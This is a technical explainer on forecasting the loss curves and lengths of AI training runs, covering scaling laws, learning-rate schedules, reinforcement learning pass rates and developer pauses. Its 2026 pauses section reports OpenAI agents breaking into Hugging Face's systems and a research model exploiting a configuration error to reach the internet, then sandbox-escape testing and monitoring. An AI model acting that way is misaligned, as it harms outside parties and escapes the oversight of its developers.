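Most of these methods assume that a curve improves steadily and that the gains shrink. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) checked this for 24 learning methods and found significant violations in about 14% of the curves, nearly twice the earlier estimate. In 11% the error rose somewhere along the curve, and in 10% the gains didn't shrink steadily (some curves did both). They counted a violation only when noise was unlikely to be the cause.

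Simple neural networks broke the pattern in 28% of cases and decision trees in less than 2%. Putting the input data on a standard scale largely fixed this for the neural networks but did little for most other methods. A power law also fitted curves that rose somewhere much worse than curves that never rose. Its typical squared error was more than ten times as large, even at the points used for the fit.

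These curves plot error against training set size, with a new model trained on tabular data for each size. The 14% therefore doesn't estimate how often the validation curve of a single long run is ill-behaved. Direct evidence on single runs is more scattered, but it also shows ill-behaved curves. On NAS-Bench-201, where curves have a bend that LC-PFN's prior lacks, every rule for stopping poor runs failed, including a simple patience rule. *Monotonic NMF*, an unpublished and undated draft on fine-tuning, describes losses that stay nearly flat at first, then fall quickly, then level off.

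A flat stretch matters more for the finishing time than for the final accuracy. If it lasts longer than the early-stopping patience, the run ends there, even if the model would have improved later. A prior built only from steadily improving curves underestimates the probability of such a stop.

### Why a frontier run is a hard case

A frontier run is, almost by definition, larger than the earlier runs used to forecast it. Its developer has few earlier runs of similar size, and such a small set may easily not include an unusual curve. If one run in ten has an unusually shaped curve, there is a 73% chance that three earlier runs include none, and a 12% chance that twenty include none.

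The public collections are also very different from large language model runs. Many of their curves come from small networks trained for about 50 epochs, compared with the single epoch planned for Olmo 3. Developers change the batch size, data mix or learning rate during a large run, as Meta and the Agaram team did, and each change can bend the curve in a way not seen in any earlier run.

Forecasters have tested only modest jumps in model size. *Monotonic NMF* learns three basic curve shapes from finished fine-tuning runs and combines them to fit a new run. In one test, the new model had 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest model in the reference set. The method could predict the final loss to within 5% of the total improvement after 8,535 of 72,000 training examples, while a power law needed 28,113. The draft is inconsistent about how many consecutive correct predictions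 it required, so its figures are weak evidence.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) applied a formula from models of up to 32 billion parameters to one with 72 billion, and the formula's curve matched the larger model's results well. But two of the formula's values had to be set separately for the larger model, presumably from its own results, so this wasn't a forecast made before the run. Both tests concerned the loss after a given amount of training, not when training would end.

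The shape assumption also becomes riskier over longer ranges. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that the LC-PFN approach can't represent a curve that improves at different rates in different regions, and instead uses a prior over curves with several breaks. This gives wider forecast ranges, which is appropriate when there is no data from the next region.

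Developers can partly make up for the lack of precedents by training smaller models with the same design and data, then using scaling laws to extrapolate from their results to the large run. They can also reserve some prior probability for curve shapes that none of the small runs showed.

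## Forecasting the loss curve of a large language model

Large language models usually train on each piece of their pretraining text only once. The training loss on a new batch therefore measures performance on unseen data, and the forecaster gets a result at every step instead of waiting for validation runs. If the run repeats its data, the training loss is no longer a test on unseen data, because the model can start to memorise the text.

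With tens of thousands of results it is easy to fit a curve, but the fit doesn't show whether the curve has the right shape. The usual starting point is a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the amount of training and the size of the model. The best known is the Chinchilla law from 2022:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + A D^{-\alpha} + B N^{-\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $L_0$ the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model and dataset become. Researchers estimate the constants from the final losses of many completed runs. For a single model, the last term doesn't change, so the loss follows the same inverse power curve that Dong and Luo fitted to validation errors.

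### Why a power law fitted mid-run misleads

A power law fits the loss well while the learning rate is constant. At a high rate, each update overshoots a little, so the parameters keep bouncing around good values. When the rate falls, the bouncing shrinks and the loss drops further than the power law predicts. A curve fitted before the rate falls will therefore miss this drop, and extrapolating a curve fitted while the rate is falling can project a temporarily faster fall in loss as the long-term trend.

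Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, added one term for the decay:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2.$$

$S_1$ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps up to step $s$. It replaces the number of steps because a step at half the rate moves the parameters only about half as far. $S_2$ measures how much the rate has fallen, and gives each reduction time to take effect:

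$$m_i = \lambda\,m_{i-1} + (\eta_{i-1} - \eta_i), \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{s} m_i,$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$. With $\lambda = 0.999$, the value used in the experiments, each cut adds its own size to $S_2$ at the first step, 0.1% less at the next, and so on. In the end it adds 1,000 times its size. Tissue and colleagues included this delay because they had lowered the rate and then raised it again, and the loss went on falling for between 300 and 1,100 steps after the rate had turned.

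For a model with 594 million parameters (not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers) and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, the fitted law was

$$L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2.$$

Suppose this model trains for 60,000 steps and the learning rate stays constant for the first 48,000. The loss is then 2.752. The law gives two very different endings, depending on what the rate does next:

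| Last 12,000 steps | $S_1$ at the end | Loss without the decay term | Reduction from decay | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 12.0 | 2.737 | 0 | 2.737 |
| Linear decay to zero | 10.8 | 2.744 | 0.075 | 2.669 |

A power law fitted at step 48,000 predicts that the loss will fall by another 0.014, but with learning-rate decay it falls by 0.083, almost six times as much. At a constant learning rate, the same model would need about 364,000 steps to reach a loss of 2.669. A forecaster who used the power law to predict when the run would reach that loss would overestimate the number of steps by a factor of six.

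Using the Chinchilla law on a partial curve causes a related error. The law describes runs that have finished their schedules. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that it is biased at intermediate steps, before the learning rate has finished falling. It also generalises poorly to a run that stops before the end of its schedule, as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did.

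### How accurate the schedule-aware laws are

Tissue and colleagues estimated their constants from two runs of 20,000 steps, one at a constant rate and one with a cosine schedule. They then predicted the whole loss curve for other runs of the same model without refitting:

| Schedule predicted | Steps | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60,000 | 0.146% |
| Cosine, down to a tenth of the peak | 60,000 | 0.159% |
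| Three stages, covering 80%, 10% and 10% of the run | 60,000 | 0.176% |
| Constant, then cosine decay to zero over the last fifth | 50,000 | 0.235% |
| Cyclic, with several rises | 60,000 | 0.322% |

At a loss of 2.75, these errors are between 0.004 and 0.009. The result for the cyclic schedule is the most impressive, because the learning rate never rose after warmup in either of the two fitted runs.

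The Multi-Power Law of Luo and colleagues has the same general form but a more detailed decay term:

$$L(t) = L_0 + A\,(S_1(t) + S_W)^{-\alpha} - B \sum_{k=1}^{t} (\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k)\,G\!\left(\eta_k^{-\gamma} S_k(t)\right),$$

$$G(x) = 1 - (Cx + 1)^{-\beta}.$$

Step numbering starts after warmup, and $S_W$ is the sum of the learning rates during warmup. $S_k(t)$ is the sum of the learning rates from step $k$ to step $t$, so it measures how much training has followed the cut at step $k$. The size of that cut, $\eta_{k-1} - \eta_k$, determines how much it can lower the loss. $G$ is the share of that reduction that has happened by step $t$. It rises from 0 towards 1 at a speed that depends on the new learning rate through $\gamma$.

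Luo and colleagues chose this form after experiments in which the learning rate dropped once and then stayed constant. The loss kept falling slowly for thousands of steps, whereas in Tissue's formula the effect of a cut dies away exponentially. With $\beta$ set to 0.4, as in their early experiments, the loss takes about 68 times as long to complete 90% of its eventual reduction as to complete half of it, compared with 3.3 times as long under exponential decay.

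They fitted the seven constants for each of three models, using a 24,000-step run at a constant rate, a 24,000-step cosine run, and a 16,000-step run in which the rate dropped to 30% of its peak. The test runs included constant and cosine schedules of 72,000 steps, two schedules with a decay only at the end, and single drops to 10% and 60%. They also fitted Tissue's law to the same training runs:

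| Parameters | Mean error in loss, Tissue's law | Mean error in loss, Multi-Power Law | Worst relative error, Multi-Power Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 | 0.70% |

Some error is unavoidable because the loss depends partly on the random seed, which changes details such as the starting parameters. When Luo and colleagues trained the smallest model with three different seeds, the losses had a standard deviation of about 0.001. The law's mean error is four or five times that, and its predictions were slightly less accurate at higher peak learning rates and over long runs.

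These are good results for small models, but the fits take a lot of training to forecast only one run. The three runs behind each fit total 64,000 steps, nearly as many as the longest run they predict. Tissue and colleagues used 40,000 steps to predict 60,000. That much training makes sense for a developer comparing many schedules, but nobody would train a frontier model two or three times to forecast the real run.

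Tissue and colleagues partly avoid this by adding model size to the formula. They fitted it to four models with 85 to 904 million parameters and predicted the loss curve of one with 1.2 billion. In that fit, the drop in loss caused by the decay grows by about 13% for each tenfold increase in model size. They also report good results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In their longest test, Luo and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter model on 1,440 tokens per parameter, about 50 times the 29 used for the largest Llama 2. They mistakenly treat the two ratios as about equal, and suggest on that basis that the test resembles a large run.

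Later work needs fewer training runs to fit a law. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) fits a related law to the loss curve of one run, which cuts the learning rate at 80% and 90% of the way through training, and predicts the curves for two other schedules. The tests used models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens.

Batch size and the choice of optimiser also affect the shape of the loss curve. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in each update, so raising the batch size has some of the same effect as lowering the learning rate. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) notes that the exponent of a scaling law can depend on the schedules for both learning rate and batch size, so it isn't a fixed property of a model and its data. Hyperball, an optimisation method that keeps the overall size of the weights fixed,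 changes the effect of a given learning rate. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces the nominal rate in the formula with an effective rate that accounts for this change, and a law fitted without Hyperball then applies to runs that use it.

A forecaster needs the planned learning rates and batch sizes as well as the loss. No formula can predict an unplanned change. Marin, an open project that trains language models, changed the batch size of its 32-billion-parameter model twice because the available hardware changed. That run also had many spikes, or sudden jumps in the loss. Tissue and Luo fitted their laws with the Huber loss, which gives outliers less influence than squared error does. This keeps a few spikes from distorting the fitted curve, but it doesn't help predict whether the model will recover from the next one.

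### Comparing a partial curve with smaller models

If a developer can't afford extra runs with the large model, complete curves from smaller ones may serve as a reference. In 2025, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, showed that the curves of different models can coincide after a simple rescaling. They trained each model for its compute-optimal length, the one that gives the lowest loss for the compute if the model size is chosen to match. They then calculated the normalised loss

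$$\ell(x) = \frac{L(xT) - L_0}{L(T) - L_0},$$

where $T$ is the full length of the run and $x$ the share completed. The numerator is the reducible loss so far, and the denominator is the reducible loss at the end. Every curve therefore ends at 1. What is surprising is that the curves also agree before the end, a result known as scaling collapse.

The language-model-style tests used transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, trained to predict chess moves or small images written as tokens. With a decaying learning rate, the loss curves of models of different sizes differed less than those of repeated runs of the same model, for up to the last half of training.

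Some of that precision comes from hindsight. Dividing each curve by its final loss removes random variation that affects the whole late part of the run, but a forecaster doesn't know the final loss while the run is in progress.

A short derivation explains the collapse at a constant rate. Let $p$ be the number of parameters, choose units that remove the constant multipliers, and write the loss after $t$ tokens as

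$$L(t, p) = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}.$$

Compute is proportional to $tp$. Minimising the loss at fixed compute gives $\mu T^{-\mu} = \nu p^{-\nu}$, so at the end of a compute-optimal run the data term is always the same multiple, $r = \nu/\mu$, of the size term. Putting this into the normalised loss gives

$$\ell(x) = \frac{r p^{-\nu} x^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}}{r p^{-\nu} + p^{-\nu}} = \frac{r x^{-\mu} + 1}{r + 1}.$$

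The model size cancels unless larger models train for too long or too short a time relative to smaller ones, in which case the curves separate. On the chess data, raising the exponent that links training length to model size from 1.02 to 1.2 was enough to break the collapse.

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on practical language models at the chip company Cerebras. Their Celerity models have between 300 million and 3.9 billion parameters. They simply divided each loss by the final loss, without subtracting $L_0$, and found that the curves coincide if three things are the same for every size:

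- the shape of the learning-rate schedule
- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the share of the run over which the optimiser averages its updates

The third depends on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step so that the effect of old updates fades. If $\eta$ is the peak learning rate and $w$ the weight decay, updates fade over about $1/(\eta w)$ steps. With Tissue's settings of 0.0002 and 0.1, that is 50,000 steps, or 83% of a 60,000-step run. If the developer extends the run to 120,000 steps, that share falls to 42% and the number of tokens per parameter doubles, so the old reference curve no longer applies.

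When the conditions hold, the forecast takes one division:

$$\text{final loss} = \frac{\text{current loss}}{\text{reference ratio at the same share of the run}}.$$

Suppose the smaller models' loss halfway through training was 1.08 times their final loss. A large run with a loss of 2.60 at its halfway point should then end at 2.407. If the correct ratio is 1.075, it will end at 2.419 instead. The forecast will be systematically too low if the smaller models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter than the large run, because runs with more tokens per parameter make more of their progress early and then stay flat for longer.

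The same comparison can show that a run has gone wrong. In the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity run, the gap between the loss curve and the reference revealed a numerical fault well before the loss began to rise. Without a reference curve, developers have to judge by eye whether a run has recovered from a spike or needs to restart from an earlier checkpoint. The reference gives them an expected loss for every step, although a gap alone doesn't identify the cause.

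### Forecasts published before the run

Marin published some of its forecasts before training began, which makes them easier to judge. Its Delphi suite consists of models trained with one recipe at many sizes, and a scaling law fitted to the smaller models is used to predict the loss of the larger ones. In the model card for one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin reports that its pre-registered forecast of the largest model's final loss was accurate to within 0.2%.

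That model has 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, it trained on 628 billion tokens in 74,883 steps, using about $10^{23}$ FLOP. The learning rate rose for the first 10% of the run, stayed constant, and then fell linearly to zero over the last 20%. The 6.7-billion-parameter model has the same schedule. Because every run in the suite ends with the same kind of decay, the forecast could use final losses alone, without a separate decay term.

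According to the card, the forecast took 300 times less compute than the run. That is roughly the ratio between $10^{23}$ FLOP and the $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, so the figure probably refers to the largest models in the fit, not the total compute of all the small runs. Even so, the extrapolation is much longer than in the tests by Tissue and Luo. It also assumes a compute-optimal recipe, while many developers train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

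In spring 2026, Marin repeated the exercise with a mixture-of-experts model of 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team had forecast a loss of 2.252 about a month earlier, and that the finished run reached a lower loss. This was still a forecast error, even though a lower loss means a better model. Two runs by one project are encouraging evidence, but too few to show how often such forecasts fail.

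Another page built on the Delphi models, *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, tests forecasts made partway through a run. It covers midtraining, a stage in which a pretrained model continues on selected data, here with a focus on mathematics. The software hides the later part of a completed run, fits a curve to the rest, and compares the predicted final loss with the real one. Each curve has the form

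$$L(\tau) = F + A\,g(\tau), \qquad g(1) = 0,$$

where $\tau$ is the share of the run completed and $F$ the predicted final loss. The user can choose logarithmic, exponential, power or S-shaped versions of $g$. All of them need the total length as an input, because without it the software can't calculate $\tau$.

These forecasts all take the length of a training run as given and predict how good the model will be at the end.

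### From an error in loss to an error in progress

Because the loss changes so slowly late in a run, a small error in it becomes a much larger error in progress. Let $R$ be the part of the loss that more data can still remove, so that $R = AD^{-\alpha}$. A small change in $R$ then corresponds to a change in $D$ of

$$\frac{\Delta D}{D} \approx \frac{\Delta L}{\alpha R}.$$

The relative error in tokens is about the error in loss divided by the product of the exponent and the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.3 and a reducible loss of 0.2, an error of 0.01 in loss is an error of $0.01/(0.3 \times 0.2)$, or about 17%, in tokens. The exact change is 19% more tokens to reach a loss 0.01 lower, or 15% fewer to stop at a loss 0.01 higher.

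The errors grow as the run approaches its floor. With the exponent still at 0.3:

| Reducible loss | Loss error of 0.001 | Loss error of 0.004 | Loss error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 3% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 7% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 13% | 33% |

The first column of errors matches the variation between random seeds that Luo and colleagues measured, and the second is close to their law's mean error on the two smaller models. So even a nearly perfect law would leave an error of a few percent in tokens late in a run.

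Suppose the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model from earlier decides to train until the loss reaches a target, and expects this to take 13 trillion tokens. If the forecast curve is off by 0.01, the developer needs about 2.2 trillion tokens more or fewer. At 190 billion tokens per day and 90% uptime, that moves the finish date by nearly 13 days. The Delphi forecast's error would also look larger if measured in tokens. If the final loss was around 2.3, an error of 0.2% is 0.0046, which converts to about 8% in tokens, assuming the same exponent and reducible loss.

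This formula is easy to misuse in three ways. $R$ must exclude the part of the loss that depends on model size, because more data can't remove it. Including it makes $R$ too large and understates the error. The exponent should come from runs with the same schedule, since *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* shows that it can change with the schedule. The formula also doesn't apply across a learning-rate decay. In the 60,000-step example, the decay removed 0.075 of loss in 12,000 steps, and converting that drop into tokens would give an enormous amount of extra training.

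If the developer has fixed the number of tokens, none of this affects the finish date. The conversion matters when the target is a particular loss, or when someone tries to infer the amount of training from the loss.

### Whether an early curve reveals the length

The formulas above suggest that the first part of a loss curve isn't enough on its own to predict how long the whole run will be. No published test appears to have checked this directly.

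Take a run at a constant learning rate. If its reducible loss follows a power law, then

$$\frac{R(2n)}{R(n)} = 2^{-\alpha}$$

for every step $n$. Doubling the amount of training always removes the same proportion of the reducible loss, whether the run goes from 1,000 steps to 2,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000. The curve has no point at which it must end. Bergsma and colleagues make a closely related observation: at a constant rate, every step is the endpoint of a shorter run. A model 10,000 steps into a 20,000-step run has the same expected loss as one 10,000 steps into a run of a million.

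Fitting $L_0$ indicates how much the loss could fall with more data, but not how much of that reduction the developer is willing to pay for.

A schedule that falls from the start does leave a trace of the planned length, because the learning rate at a given step is lower in a shorter run. The trace is small. Tissue's fitted law gives these losses for two runs of the same model, both with a linear decay to zero:

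| Step | Planned length 60,000 | Planned length 120,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3.020 | 3.018 | 0.002 |
| 30,000 | 2.776 | 2.780 | 0.005 |
| 60,000 | 2.707 | 2.716 | 0.008 |

At step 6,000, one run is 10% done and the other 5%, but their losses differ by only 0.002. Halfway through the shorter run, the difference is still within the range of the law's prediction errors. The difference would be even harder to see in practice, because a forecaster who doesn't know the schedule has to estimate $L_0$, $A$ and $\alpha$ from the same curve, and small changes in those values would hide it.

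If the learning rate stays constant until a final decay, runs of different lengths have identical early loss curves, so an observer can't infer a run's length from its curve until the decay starts. Tissue and colleagues find that a decay over 10% to 20% of the run usually works best. If the loss suddenly starts to fall faster at step 48,000 and the developer uses a decay of this length, the run is already at least 80% done and will end between about 53,000 and 60,000 steps. A change in the training data can cause a similar drop, which an observer could mistake for the start of the decay.

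Scaling collapse also requires the run's total length, because the same current loss can lead to different final losses depending on how much of the run is done. Suppose the reference is the constant-rate formula with $r = 1$ and $\mu = 0.3$, and the current reducible loss is 0.45. If the run is 10% done, the reference ratio is 1.50 and the final reducible loss will be 0.30. If it is 20% done, the ratio is 1.31 and the final reducible loss will be 0.34.

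Someone who knows the developer's recipe can forecast the length of a training run without seeing any losses. If a model has 25 billion parameters and its developer always trains for 20 tokens per parameter, the forecast is 500 billion tokens. For the largest Delphi model, this forecast would have been 20% too low. Assuming 20 tokens per parameter would give a much too low forecast for a developer who trains small models far past the compute-optimal point. Celerity's longest runs used 234 tokens per parameter, nearly twelve times as many.

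## Reinforcement learning, and runs that people cut short, extend or pause

Forecasters need a different measure of progress for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because the reinforcement learning loss barely changes as the model improves. For each problem, or prompt, the model writes several answers and the software rewards the correct ones. In GRPO, a widely used method, the software then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

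Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. If four are correct, the average is −0.5. Subtracting this average gives each correct answer +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5, and the total is zero. If the model improves and gets 12 right, each correct answer gets +0.5 and each wrong one −1.5, and the total is zero again. The loss is a weighted average of these values, and the weights are about equal when an update begins, so the loss is close to zero whether the model is weak or strong.

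Validation loss on held-out text isn't much better, because it measures how well the model predicts one particular text, while reinforcement learning rewards any correct answer, however it's worded. So a model can learn to solve more problems without getting better at predicting the reference solutions.

Developers therefore follow the average reward or the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct. The pass rate on the training problems can mislead too. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) dropped a problem from later epochs once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. This leaves harder problems, so the training pass rate can stay flat while the model improves. They instead measured progress on 1,000 held-out maths problems, sampling 16 answers to each every 100 steps. At a pass rate of 60%, the standard error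 from sampling those 16,000 answers is at most 0.4 percentage points.

### Extrapolating the pass rate

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, and in practice it levels off well below that. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The fit excludes roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbs quickly and doesn't follow the curve. The software tries many combinations of $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$, finds the best $B$ for each, and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error.

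They tested the method by fitting the curve to the first part of a run and then continuing the run:

| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extrapolated to (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 45,000 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, variants of the recipe | 8,000 | 16,000 |

In their plots, the later results lie close to the extrapolated curves. For the longest run, the S-shaped curve put the ceiling at 64.5%, and the pass rate levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same results, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, put the ceiling at 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that to 74%, while the S-shaped curve still gave 64.5%. The two formulas are nearly identical late in a run, so a power law can work there, but little is left to forecast by then.

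Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of each other's middle value, and Khatri and colleagues use a margin of two points. How much this matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Take an invented run that starts at a pass rate of 25%, reaches 45% after 5,000 GPU-hours, and reaches 55% after 15,000. Curves with ceilings of 63%, 65% and 67% can all pass exactly through these results:

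| Ceiling | Pass rate at 30,000 GPU-hours | GPU-hours to reach 61% | GPU-hours to reach 63% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 58.8% | 62,000 | never |
| 65% | 59.3% | 45,000 | 95,000 |
| 67% | 59.7% | 39,000 | 64,000 |

The last two columns come from solving the formula for compute:

$$C = C_{\text{mid}} \left(\frac{R - R_0}{A - R}\right)^{1/B}.$$

If the developer has set a budget of 30,000 GPU-hours, all three curves predict nearly the same pass rate. But if the developer plans to stop at a pass rate of 61%, the compute forecasts range from 39,000 to 62,000 GPU-hours, and the run may never reach 63%. The published tests cover the easier task, predicting the pass rate at a given amount of compute.

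The run's length would be easier to forecast if the developer instead stopped once another 10,000 GPU-hours would add less than one percentage point. Under the three curves, the run would then end at about 31,000, 35,000 and 39,000 GPU-hours, a much narrower range than for the 61% target. It therefore helps to ask the developer what would make them stop, even if the answer is rough. The curve may not show that the end is near, because runs like those of Khatri and colleagues keep the learning rate constant, with no final decay.

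The method also depends on the recipe staying stable. The starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the software was cutting off more than 10% of answers for exceeding the length limit. A curve fitted before that point would have predicted steady improvement, so the share of cut-off answers is worth plotting next to the pass rate.

Small changes to the training recipe can also change the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early gains but raised the ceiling. If a developer changes one of these settings during a run, the forecaster should start a new fit.

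All these forecasts also needed a lot of data from the run itself. The longest extrapolation was to 2.8 times the compute used for the fit, and the forecast for the 100,000-hour run used the run's first half. Marin's Delphi forecast extrapolated to 300 times the compute of its largest small models, but it predicted only the final loss of a finished pretraining run.

GPU-hours are a sensible unit here because steps use different amounts of GPU time. In most of the experiments, 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated answers, and a step takes longer when the answers are longer. On 80 GPUs, 16,000 GPU-hours take a little over eight days without interruptions.

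An error in the forecast length of the reinforcement-learning stage affects total compute more when that stage is large. Khatri and colleagues put the stage at 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so doubling it would add less than 4% to the total. They report that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, doubling the stage adds 50%.

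### BloombergGPT: stopping on the validation loss

BloombergGPT, from 2023, shows how people can end a pretraining run that no automatic rule controls. The model had 50.6 billion parameters, and its developers had 709 billion tokens of training data, enough for about 172,600 steps. They tested it on the whole validation set every 300 steps.

For most of the run, both losses fell steadily. After step 115,500, the developers saw that the validation loss was flat or rising, and made these changes:

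| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 115,500 | Cut the learning rate to two-thirds |
| 129,900 | Halved the learning rate and added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training |
| 137,100 | Halved the learning rate again |
| 146,000 | Stopped, because the validation loss was no longer improving |

They then went back and kept the model from step 139,200, based on its validation loss and its results on other tests. The run therefore has three possible lengths:

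| | Steps | Tokens | Compute ($6PD$) | Share of a full pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass over the data | 172,600 | 709 billion | $2.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 100% |
| Point at which training stopped | 146,000 | 597 billion | $1.81 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 84% |
| Model kept | 139,200 | 569 billion | $1.73 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | 80% |

A forecast based on the full pass would have overestimated the compute of the finished model by 25%. The 28 billion tokens between the last two rows took machine time but contributed nothing to the model. The table leaves out several partial runs that the developers abandoned or rolled back, which also contributed nothing.

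The time left was harder to predict. Training up to step 139,200 took about 53 days, so at the average pace the run reached step 115,500 around day 44. A full pass would have taken another 22 days, but training stopped after about 12.

Simulating an early-stopping rule probably wouldn't have improved the forecast, because no single value of patience describes both of the developers' decisions. The flat validation loss was a useful warning, but they continued for another 30,500 steps, or about 100 validation points, and kept lowering the learning rate. After the best checkpoint, they waited for only 22 more validation points. A forecaster on day 44 would have had to guess how many times the developers would intervene and how much each learning-rate cut would lower the loss. The laws of Tissue and Luo could have helped estimate the drop in loss if the forecaster had known the size of the cuts.

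The developers thought that much longer training might still have improved the model. The flat curve was not proof that it had finished learning, and another team might have continued to the end of the data.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 for reasons unrelated to the loss or the pass rate. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release.

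OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold after those two weeks because it wanted to test its safeguards and the models' behaviour in smaller runs first. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A forecaster who applied the two-week figure to every run would have predicted too early a restart for the largest one.

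The two posts also leave it unclear whether the large run had begun before the hold. The August post calls it "planned", while the September post uses the word "restarted". If a run hasn't begun, a hold delays its start and finish by the same amount, but for a run already under way, the forecaster also needs to know how many steps were completed and whether the developer will continue from the last checkpoint or start again.

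OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found.

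If the September pause included the large run, that run was active for at most 23 of the 34 days between 28 August and 1 October, an uptime of at most 68% even before counting hardware faults. It is better to estimate ordinary uptime only from days when the developer allowed training, and to treat pauses separately. Including the 11 paused days would spread a rare event over every later week of the forecast.

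The new safeguards can also slow an active run or stop it briefly. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the model use it monitors. In a run that uses 64 of its 80 GPUs to generate answers, as in Khatri's experiments, monitoring would need the equivalent of nearly 13 GPUs. If the developer added no machines, the run would take 16% longer. When OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

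On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to improve security and alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In an essay quoted there, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that no incident caused the delay. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

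January is therefore the earliest start month, and the announcement doesn't give a latest one. The length of the delay is also unclear. If training begins on 1 January, a delay of exactly six weeks means it was originally due to start on 20 November. But a move from 1 November to 31 January also fits "from November to January", and that would be a delay of 13 weeks.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training begins. Its author still believes Anthropic moved something, because the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement there carries legal risk. The objection is fair, because without a dated plan an outsider can't tell how late a run is or score a forecast of its start.

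### Putting decisions into the forecast

No loss curve would have predicted any of these pauses. A forecaster can still allow for them, starting with a base rate, which is how often similar runs changed course in the past. The best source is a developer's own list of runs, with the length planned at the start and the length in the end. If $k$ of $n$ earlier runs changed course, a simple estimate for the next one is

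$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

With three changes in 12 runs, this gives 29%. If there were no changes in five runs, it gives 14%, which is more sensible than estimating zero from so few runs.

Published cases are a poor guide to how often people cut short, extend or pause runs, because people write about runs in which something unusual happened. They are more useful for judging how much a run's length changes. The changes to pretraining for Olmo 3 and BloombergGPT ranged from a 20% cut to a 19% extension. Reinforcement learning runs can change much more; Olmo 3's, for example, was extended from about five days to 26.

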